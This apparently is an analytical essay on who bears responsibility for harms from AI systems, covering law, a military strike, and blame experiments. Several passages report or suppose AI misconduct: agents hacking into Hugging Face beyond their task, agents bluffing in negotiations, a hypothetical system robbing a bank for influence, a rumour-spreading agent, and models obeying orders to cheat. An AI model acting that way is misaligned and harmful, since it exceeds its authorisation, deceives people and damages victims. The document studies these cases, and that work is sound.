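If each of n members can bear at most 1 − a of the responsibility, where a is the autonomy, their combined share is less than 1 whenever a is greater than 1 − 1/n. With three members and an autonomy of 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility with no one.

The arithmetic is correct, but the requirements conflict even without AI or a loop. Suppose a builder knowingly leaves a loose slab on a roof, with a 10% chance that it will fall and kill someone, and it does. If he is the only person who contributed, completeness requires his share of responsibility to be 1, while foreseeability limits it to 0.1, so no division meets both requirements. The mistake is treating the probability of a harm as a limit on responsibility for it. The builder could have foreseen a serious risk, which is what people ordinarily ask about.

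The limit of 1 − a doesn't follow either, because someone who can't predict what an agent will do may still be able to predict the result. If nine of an agent's ten possible actions would kill the patient, a doctor who has no idea which one it will choose can still foresee a high probability of death.

Even a system that meets all four requirements might not satisfy a victim's family, because machines as well as people can be assigned responsibility, and an arrangement that assigned all of it to an AI agent could count as complete. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent. They also say that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole. They are right to draw attention to feedback loops, which make outcomes harder to foresee, but they do not show that autonomous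 AI makes accountability impossible.

### The school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

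Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The press reports describe old intelligence and unheeded warnings, and don't mention a machine that had learned to do something nobody could have foreseen. If the reports are accurate, people could have done better, so this was not the gap that Matthias described and looks closer to Kiener's abundance of responsibility. If checking the intelligence and acting on a warning would each have stopped the strike, then both failures were decisive, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

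Palantir could be right about its software, because a program that displays an old record exactly as it was stored is working correctly. Investigators would still need to answer the most important questions, which are whether the program should have warned users about the record's age and whose job it was to keep the records up to date.

Amodei's point about the final decision is also incomplete. Sparrow foresaw this defence in 2007, when he asked whether a pilot is responsible for destroying a target that an AI system has wrongly identified. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked at once, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But if an officer had only a few minutes and no other source of information, that officer would have had little real control over the strike, even with the power to approve it. The officer could still be blamed,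 as the desk nurse could. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) expects blame to fall this way wherever an organisation has not made clear who is responsible for what.

The clearest gap in the Minab case is in public accountability. Sparrow holds that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not published an answer. Secrecy is enough to cause this gap, whether or not anyone understands the AI model. The Pentagon could close much of it by publishing who approved the target, how old the intelligence was, what Maven showed them and who received the warnings.

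## How the law divides responsibility between developers, deployers and users

The family of the woman who died in the waiting room can sue without first settling what responsibility is. A court will decide whether the developer, the hospital or the nurse owes them money, and how much each owes if more than one is liable. Judges and legislators have four main reasons for holding one party liable rather than another: it could have foreseen the harm, it could have prevented the harm most cheaply, it profits from the activity, or it can afford to pay.

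In this case the four reasons point to different people. The developer foresaw the danger because its tests showed that the system did badly on heart attacks without chest pain. The hospital's manager would have foreseen it too after reading the test report, but the nurse had no such warning.

The developer could also have prevented the death most cheaply. Suppose it could correct the fault at 100 hospitals for $300,000, or $3,000 per hospital. Paying a nurse to walk round the waiting room might cost each hospital $200,000 a year. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, since they then have a reason to do so. But a nurse might also catch faults that nobody has thought of yet, which a correction for one known fault would not fix.

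The developer profits from selling the system, and the hospital profits from paying fewer nurses. If liability depended on ability to pay, a developer that is a start-up with ten staff and no insurance might not be held liable, and the hospital would pay for a fault it could not have corrected. That seems unfair to the hospital, but otherwise the family would get nothing.

Liability rules also affect how companies behave. A company that is liable only for dangers it knows about has a reason not to look for them. A rule that always makes the richest party pay gives a careless start-up no reason to improve. More than three parties can also be involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the question of who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open-source model and runs it on a cloud provider's computers, and the agent harms another company.

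### Hilbert's five layers

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes that courts trace the human choices behind a system in the order people made them. Every machine-learning system starts with an objective that somebody chose, and people make more choices at each later stage.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot tells a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that he can safely take ibuprofen for his sore knee. The combination can cause dangerous bleeding, and he ends up in intensive care.

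| Layer | Who chooses | What might have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developer | The developer rewarded answers that users liked, and users prefer a clear yes to "ask a pharmacist" |
| 1. Training | Developer | The training data included many posts by people who take ibuprofen safely |
| 2. Deployment | Deployer | The hospital offered the chatbot as a source of advice on medicines and gave no warning |
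| 3. Use | User | The man asked about his "blood pills" without naming them |
| 4. Care after deployment | Users and operators | A pharmacist had reported a similar answer three weeks earlier, and nobody acted |

At each layer, Hilbert asks three questions. The first is whether the choice was the party's own, and how specific its intention was. The second is whether the choice helped cause the harm, and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. The third is what share of the responsibility the party should bear. Nobody intended the man to bleed, so the answers depend on how much each party knew or should have known.

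He explains the grading with dice. Someone who makes a die with a six on every side intends every six, while someone who makes a fair die chooses only the odds. If harm follows whenever the fair die lands on the same number five times in a row, its maker can't predict when that will happen but can calculate that the chance in any five rolls is about 1 in 1,300. (Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is roughly the chance for one particular number.) A clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer didn't choose the answer about ibuprofen, but it chose the process that made such answers more or less likely.

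In the warfarin case, the hospital would probably bear a large share of the responsibility, because it chose a risky use and then ignored a report. The patient, who asked an ordinary question, would bear little or none. The developer's share would depend on whether it had warned against medical use and whether a different design would have made fewer such mistakes.

Hilbert says that human intention can still be traced through every step of today's systems. This doesn't fully answer the responsibility gap, because Matthias questioned whether people could foresee the harm, not whether they had made choices. Hilbert replies that they need to foresee only the category of harm, and bad medical advice from a medical chatbot is easy to foresee. The layers are most useful as a checklist that keeps an investigator from settling on the last person to touch the machine, but they don't quantify anyone's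 share of responsibility. Hilbert has also testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, so he is not a detached observer of disputes over who should pay.

Hilbert admits that the courts lack good ways to divide blame among many companies, prove fault inside a model nobody can fully explain, deal with faults that appear after sale, and act quickly. The man's lawyers, for example, could not identify the setting inside the model that produced the bad answer. Hilbert would have courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and require the company to prove that it took enough care. When many companies contribute, he suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, under which a polluter must prove how small its share was. Another model is the American vaccine fund, which is paid for by a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come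 from settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury.

### Whom the experts would hold responsible

Most AI experts would look to the actors at the top of Hilbert's list to address AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and could revise their views after seeing what others said. They rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing 24 risks, including fraud, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and the concentration of power.

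The experts assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. One expert compared false information from AI with that on social media, where individuals are responsible for what they share but platforms should bear most of the responsibility. Another thought that making affected people responsible would add to the harm, since they cannot reduce the risk.

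The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls this mismatch a "responsibility gap", though here the experts know whom they want to act, unlike in the gap Matthias described. Such mismatches are normal. In aviation, for example, passengers suffer most in a crash, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are the people who prevent crashes. The initiative worries that AI, unlike aviation, has few binding standards and little enforcement to make those responsible prevent harm.

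The survey is less useful for deciding a lawsuit. Its definition of responsibility combines how far an actor ought to take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. That covers prevention and cause, but not who profits. The survey also covers who should deal with a risk in advance, and that can be a different party from the one who should pay afterwards. A government may have a strong duty to regulate hospital software, but the woman's family usually can't sue it for passing a weak law.

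### Negligence

Courts have so far dealt with AI mainly through negligence, product liability and the law of principal and agent, all of which are much older than the technology. Negligence asks whether someone took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula, by which a party is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a nurse walking round the waiting room would save one patient every four years, and the court values a death at $5 million. The expected loss is 0.25 × $5 million = $1.25 million a year. The nurse costs $200,000, so the hospital was careless to cut the post.

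The formula is the same whether a person or a machine ordered the queue, which is close to what Ayres and Balkin want. The hard part with a new AI agent is that the hospital may have no good estimate of P.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a company gains little by blaming its software. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answer. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and, without requiring the passenger to find out who had built the chatbot, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

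### Product liability

A product liability claim concerns the product rather than the conduct of a particular employee. American lawyers usually argue that a design is defective because a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts used to exclude most software from product liability by treating it as information or a service.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company that ran a chatbot after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to it and killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creativity and that its words were protected speech. A federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims continue and declined, at this early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech. Google, which did not run the chatbot, also remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied the underlying technology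 knowing the risks. The judge decided only whether the case could go ahead, not whether either company was at fault.

Plaintiffs in such cases can now show what a better design would achieve. In tests cited by Hilbert of how safely models handle emotional grooming and manipulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, its later GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and GPT-5.4 scored 77%. A company that has already built a much safer model can hardly argue that a safer design was impossible.

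Product liability suits AI agents less well than chatbots. Courts traditionally ask whether a product was defective when it left the manufacturer, but an agent's danger depends heavily on the accounts and permissions the customer gives it later. The four-hour agent could not falsify waiting times unless the hospital let it edit the records.

### The law of principal and agent

In agency law the principal, the person for whom an agent acts, is responsible for what the agent does within the job, as an employer is when a delivery driver hits a cyclist. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. Dickinson Wright points out that this is bad for companies. An employer can sometimes avoid paying by showing that the driver was off on private business, but a company can't use that defense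 for an AI agent if the law treats it as a tool.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court decided only that the claim could go forward, although Hilbert writes that a company was held liable in this case. The alleged agent is Workday the company, not its software. If the theory succeeds, a developer that screens applicants for thousands of employers could be held directly liable for its screening decisions, and applicants would not have to sue each employer separately.

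An ordinary user can be a principal too. Under a law that nearly every American state has adopted, a program can make a binding contract for its user even if no person reviews the deal. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, imagines someone who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The hotel could not have known that the agent had misjudged its user's budget, so there is a good case for enforcing the booking. The user might then have a claim against the developer. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would set standards for verifying what a user has authorised an agent to do, but would not settle when the agent's mistakes bind the user.

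### Statutes and bills as of December 2026

The United States has no federal law on who is liable for AI agents, but California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under AB 316, a company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another party was more at fault. The law therefore rules out arguments like Air Canada's, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, but it creates no new duty and doesn't say how to divide damages between the parties.

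One of two bills in Congress that would go further is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to reasonably safeguard an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Its prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

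The older AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, covers harm from AI products more generally. It combines two of the principles. According to Mondaq, a deployer could be liable for misusing a system or changing it without permission, but could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent. The hospital would be more likely to stay in the case if the developer had gone bankrupt, even though the hospital's conduct would be the same.

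The European Union tried to deal with fault and defective products separately. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove that somebody was at fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. Under the directive, software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court will presume a defect. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof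 excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. This is close to the remedy Hilbert wants. A deployer that substantially modifies a system before putting it into service can count as its manufacturer, so a hospital that retrained its ranking system might take on the developer's liability.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to private individuals' property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or a company's losses, so it would have helped neither Mobley nor Hugging Face. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers. Someone who wants to sue a European hospital for carelessly using an AI system that has no defect still has to prove fault under national law. The withdrawn directive would have made the most difference in such cases.

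### Contracts that pass the bill to the customer

Some developers are using contracts to shift liability to their customers, even as legislators try to place it on developers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now tells business customers that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

A "solely responsible" clause binds only the companies that agree to it. The woman's family didn't sign it, so they can still sue the developer. Suppose they sue both companies, and a court awards $5 million and finds the developer 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. The court lets the family collect the full amount from either company, and they collect it from the hospital, which is easier to find. Normally the hospital could recover $3.5 million from the developer. Under the clause it may recover nothing, in which case the developer loses most of its financial reason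 to correct the fault.

A developer could reply that the hospital knows its own wards, decides what the system may do, and gets a lower price for accepting the risk. This is reasonable between two large companies with good lawyers. A small hospital is in a weaker position because it must accept standard terms and can't inspect the model it has accepted liability for. The European directive stops companies from using a contract to escape liability to the injured person, but leaves them considerable freedom to decide how to divide the cost among themselves. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, has a part headed "Unconscionable liability limitations", so Congress may eventually ban the most one-sided terms.

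### Proving intent after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had built the agents, was running them and had set their task, so responsibility did not have to be divided between a developer, a deployer and a user. The hard question was whether the laws against hacking applied at all.

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets a victim who loses at least $5,000 sue. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, but some of the agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task. If employees had written this, it would be strong evidence of intent, and a court might well attribute their knowledge to the company.

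It is much less clear how a court should treat the same words from a program. If the program is only an instrument, it has no knowledge to attribute to anyone. If the court instead treats it like an employee, OpenAI could argue that the agents were acting outside their job, though this defence would be weak because they were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest looking at the decision to run the system instead of the moment of harm. A person is reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, and according to Hilbert it had deliberately switched off safety classifiers to see the agents' full ability, so it knew they were dangerous. It may not have known that they could escape, and a prosecutor would have to show that it knew of that risk and ignored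 it. Gervais and Nay add that courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to run tests.

Recklessness alone would not be enough under current federal law, however, because even the offence of recklessly causing damage requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally. The Hawley–Murphy bill would remove much of this difficulty in cases against developers. OpenAI could hardly deny having reason to know that agents in a hacking test could hack, so the argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill's rule for operators is more awkward, because if the agent itself must act recklessly, a court would have to decide what it means for a program to disregard a risk. The bill could not make the July attack a crime, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

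Some plaintiffs are already trying other legal approaches. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI replies that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, but American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness when the victim had no prior relationship with the defendant and lost only money.

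### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay think courts can treat what an AI agent does as intentional without treating the agent as a person. They separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the system has legal status, whose conduct its behaviour counts as, and how the law should manage the risk. A court can answer the second question without answering the first. It would consider how much the system decides for itself, whether it persists despite obstacles, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and how risky the setting is.

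They tested two of these features. In 50 trials where agents faced a series of obstacles, no agent drifted from its goal, though some gave up on carrying it out. In 100 negotiations between agents, every pair reached a deal, and the agents often bluffed without being told to, for example by inventing a budget limit. A company that sends an agent to negotiate should therefore expect it to mislead people, and Gervais and Nay would generally hold the company to the result.

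Gervais and Nay answer the possible objection that this amounts to legal personhood. They argue that a finding of intent in a contract case would not carry over to a criminal one, that the AI system would gain no rights, and that a person or company would still be financially liable. Their answer is convincing as long as there is a person or company to hold liable.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard start from the possibility that there is nobody. They sort AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether someone controls and answers for them, much as medieval English law sorted animals. The examples come from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) and Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

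| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a system that helps to rank emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

If a dog bites someone, the victim can sue its owner. By the same reasoning, the hospital and the ranking system's developer would be responsible for the system. Weinstock wants AI agents to carry digital dog tags that identify their owner and their permissions, so that a bank could refuse any agent without a tag. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests a legal status like a corporation's, so that victims could sue them, and insurance pools or public funds to pay compensation.

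Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, which seems wrong. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but everyone knew whose they were. They were more like an escaped pit bull, and the distinction matters because Hugging Face had someone to sue.

### The case against personhood

Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, that legal personhood would not settle who answers for an AI agent's actions. For two thousand years the law has recognised persons that are not human, including corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. All of them act through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace, but an AI agent can act without one.

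Rajagopalan tests five doctrines: agency, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail when nobody can identify a developer or deployer, because each needs someone to hold liable. Making the agent a legal person would give the victim a defendant to sue, but not a representative to question, money to collect or a way to stop the agent.

Gervais and Nay note that the law of several American states lets an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A person harmed by such a company could sue it and find that it has no money to pay damages. Ohio's House Bill 469 would ban any form of legal personhood for AI, the Institute for Family Studies reports. The ban would stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their software, but it would not provide a defendant when an AI agent with no owner robs someone.

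Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, proof that someone can pay for the harm they do, and records kept for as long as they operate. The authorities would be able to suspend them. This is more practical than personhood, and the dog tags would fit easily into it, but people who want an untraceable agent won't register one. Aviation authorities can ground an unregistered plane because it needs a runway. Since agents need computers and often payment accounts, the scheme would depend on cloud providers and banks refusing to serve unregistered agents. A thief with his own computers could still run an unregistered agent, and its victims would need a compensation fund.

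## How people assign blame to humans and machines

In an American negligence trial, a jury usually decides who was at fault. Jurors' ideas about blame therefore affect which companies have a reason to make their systems safer, regardless of what philosophers conclude about responsibility. Psychologists study these ideas by having people read short stories about an accident or a crime and rate how much each person or machine involved is to blame.

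### An AI system that robs a bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five such experiments for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. In the first story, which 50 people read, a user called Henry Brown tells an AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention hacking, but the system chooses by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

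Participants rated Henry and the system separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution. The system's average ratings were 80.4 for causing the loss and 78.4 for blame, compared with 42.2 and 45 for Henry. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the answers mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% rule-breaking.

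About 160 other people each read one of three versions that gave the system more or less freedom. When Henry told it to get the money by breaking into the bank, the result reversed, and participants rated him above the system both as a cause (82 to 62) and for blame (87 to 47). When he only asked for money, the system again got the higher ratings, averaging 74 for blame to Henry's 50. In the third version, he asked for nothing but talked about his political plans and his need for funds, and the system worked out that money would increase its own influence and robbed the bank. Participants judged this almost exactly as they judged the vague request, with blame averaging 73 for the system and 49 for Henry.

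Oddly, participants blamed Henry as much for a conversation as for a request. The story says his remarks triggered the system's behaviour, which may have made them sound more like a cause. Otherwise, participants seem to have cared who chose the crime, not who chose the goal behind it. Carlsmith would consider a system that steals to gain influence much more dangerous than one that takes a request too far, but the participants were rating blame for one crime, not the risk of another.

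A further 160 people read stories with the roles swapped, so that the AI system gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Here are their ratings combined with those from the previous experiment:

| What the party did | Human: cause, blame | AI system: cause, blame |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 82, 87 | 56, 57 |
| Carried out that order | 84, 87 | 62, 47 |
| Made a vague request for money | 51, 50 | 27, 26 |
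| Chose to hack in response | 93, 94 | 80, 74 |

In every row, the human got higher ratings for doing the same thing. Participants blamed Henry more than the system even when the system ordered the crime and he obeyed. Each row compares people from two separate experiments. Those who read the swapped stories were about seven years older on average, but age is unlikely to explain gaps in blame of 20 to 40 points.

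Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI system that follows an order as having little choice, whereas a person given the same order can refuse. In earlier research where one human gave the order and another carried it out, participants generally saw the one who carried it out as the greater cause of the outcome.

The last two experiments added more parties. In one, the developer had not done enough safety testing to catch the fault. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the system's at 68, and Henry's at 36 when he had made only the vague request. He had averaged 50 without a developer in the story. The drop was only just statistically significant, but it is striking because the new story made him look more careless by having him leave the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, participants gave him 88 and the developer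 78. That developer had learned from tests that the system could suggest such attacks and released it anyway.

In the other experiment, the story described the AI system as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame rating for the vague request fell to 28, though he had done nothing differently. People blamed him less when there were more parties to blame, even though the ratings, like Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, did not have to add up to a fixed total. A defence lawyer could exploit this by bringing as many other parties as possible into the story.

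### Why other experiments disagree

Experiments on car crashes seem to contradict each other. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, with no significant difference between human and machine. If both made a mistake by failing to swerve, people blamed the machine less than the human. A machine as the main driver received an average blame rating of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it had made the same mistake.

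*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes, though the difference was fairly small. Each participant (198 in one experiment and 317 in another) read about only one kind of driver. Participants thought the automated cars were more likely to make a mistake, so they weren't blaming them simply for falling short of expectations. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while expecting them to drive worse.

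These results conflict less than they appear to. In the bank stories and in Awad and colleagues' crashes, when only one party had done wrong, participants put most of the blame on that party. When a human and a machine had both done wrong, participants blamed the human more. Franklin and colleagues' stories had no second driver who could draw blame away from the machine.

The kind of wrong may also matter, since a crash is usually a mistake and a bank robbery is a crime. People may demand better driving from a machine but feel that only a human can be fully guilty of theft. That would explain why they blamed Henry more than the AI system for choosing the robbery, but did not blame human drivers more than automated cars for the same error.

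Results in other settings are just as mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision, blamed humans and AI systems about equally in mental health care, and blamed robots more than humans for not sacrificing one person to save several. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study of drone strikes that could kill a child. Comparing both choices showed that people held a human pilot far more responsible for calling off the strike than for launching it, but blamed AI systems about equally for either.

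Researchers also differ in whom they let participants blame. Awad and colleagues averaged the ratings for the car and its manufacturer, while Carro and Lagnado asked about the system and its developer separately. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that when a service robot makes a mistake, people hold it less responsible than they would a human employee, and hold the company more responsible. An experiment that asked only about the robot would make people look lenient towards machines.

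### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology by shifting blame to the operator.

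One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that showed the water level directly. Another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

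Official rules can also shift blame onto human operators. The autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected before the crash because ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. Airbus knew about this problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, which left only the pilots to blame.

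Elish doesn't think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had studied them for months and found the manufacturer at fault.

The timing may explain why the experiments only partly support the idea. Awad and colleagues' participants did blame the human more when both drivers failed. But in the bank story with inadequate testing, Henry got the lowest rating even though he had not watched the system continuously, as the developer said users should. Those participants had read the results of an investigation, which the first news reports after an accident rarely contain. Soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not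 rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been off.

Operators may also expect to take the blame. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. Nobody on board would have to steer or use the pedals, but 21 chose the crew for an ordinary journey and 19 for an emergency. Those who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility. Professional duty may make people feel answerable for a vehicle they don't drive, though one fire station is too small a sample to generalise from.

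### Whether public opinion can close a responsibility gap

Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants held the developer responsible even when the system had chosen the crime. This shows that people want to hold a human responsible, but Matthias asked whether doing so would be fair, a question that surveys can't settle. Even if everyone blamed an ambulance crew for a crash that nobody on board could have prevented, the blame could still be unfair.

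The developer in the bank stories was also plainly at fault, having either ignored a test result or tested too little. To get closer to the case Matthias had in mind, researchers would need a story in which both the developer and the user had taken proper care. Even then, the results would show whom people blame, and whether that blame is justified would still be a matter for philosophical argument. *Hiding Behind Machines*, which used punishment as a measure of blame, similarly cautions that people can punish someone without any ethical justification.

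The experiments are better evidence of how jurors might react, though jurors hear lawyers' arguments and discuss the case together. They also have to decide who pays, which may not follow from who is most to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

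### Whether delegating makes people less honest

People who expect a machine to take some of the blame may behave worse in the first place. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in the journal Nature, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the lying for them. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways:

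| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose the examples from which the machine would learn | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at almost the same rates.

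Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's moral reluctance to lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can gain from a lie without telling the machine to lie. This explanation fits the order of the results, but it doesn't explain why a quarter of the people who had to spell out every false report still cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves, a difference the researchers had not expected. Having something else tell the lie may make cheating easier even when the instruction is explicit. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the evidence for their explanation comes from participants' behaviour.

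The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. This makes it less likely that the dial exaggerated the effect because someone could choose a middle setting without thinking of it as lying.

They then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines for significantly more of it than humans. The difference was small in a similar experiment about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%.

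The machines were much more obedient, though. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two experiments, even though refusing cost them money. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of the user's instructions, but it is hard to write such a ban for every task in advance. All four models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Even so, a clerk who refuses to falsify waiting times is a safeguard that a hospital could lose by automating, and the hospital would need to test whether the replacement software would refuse too.

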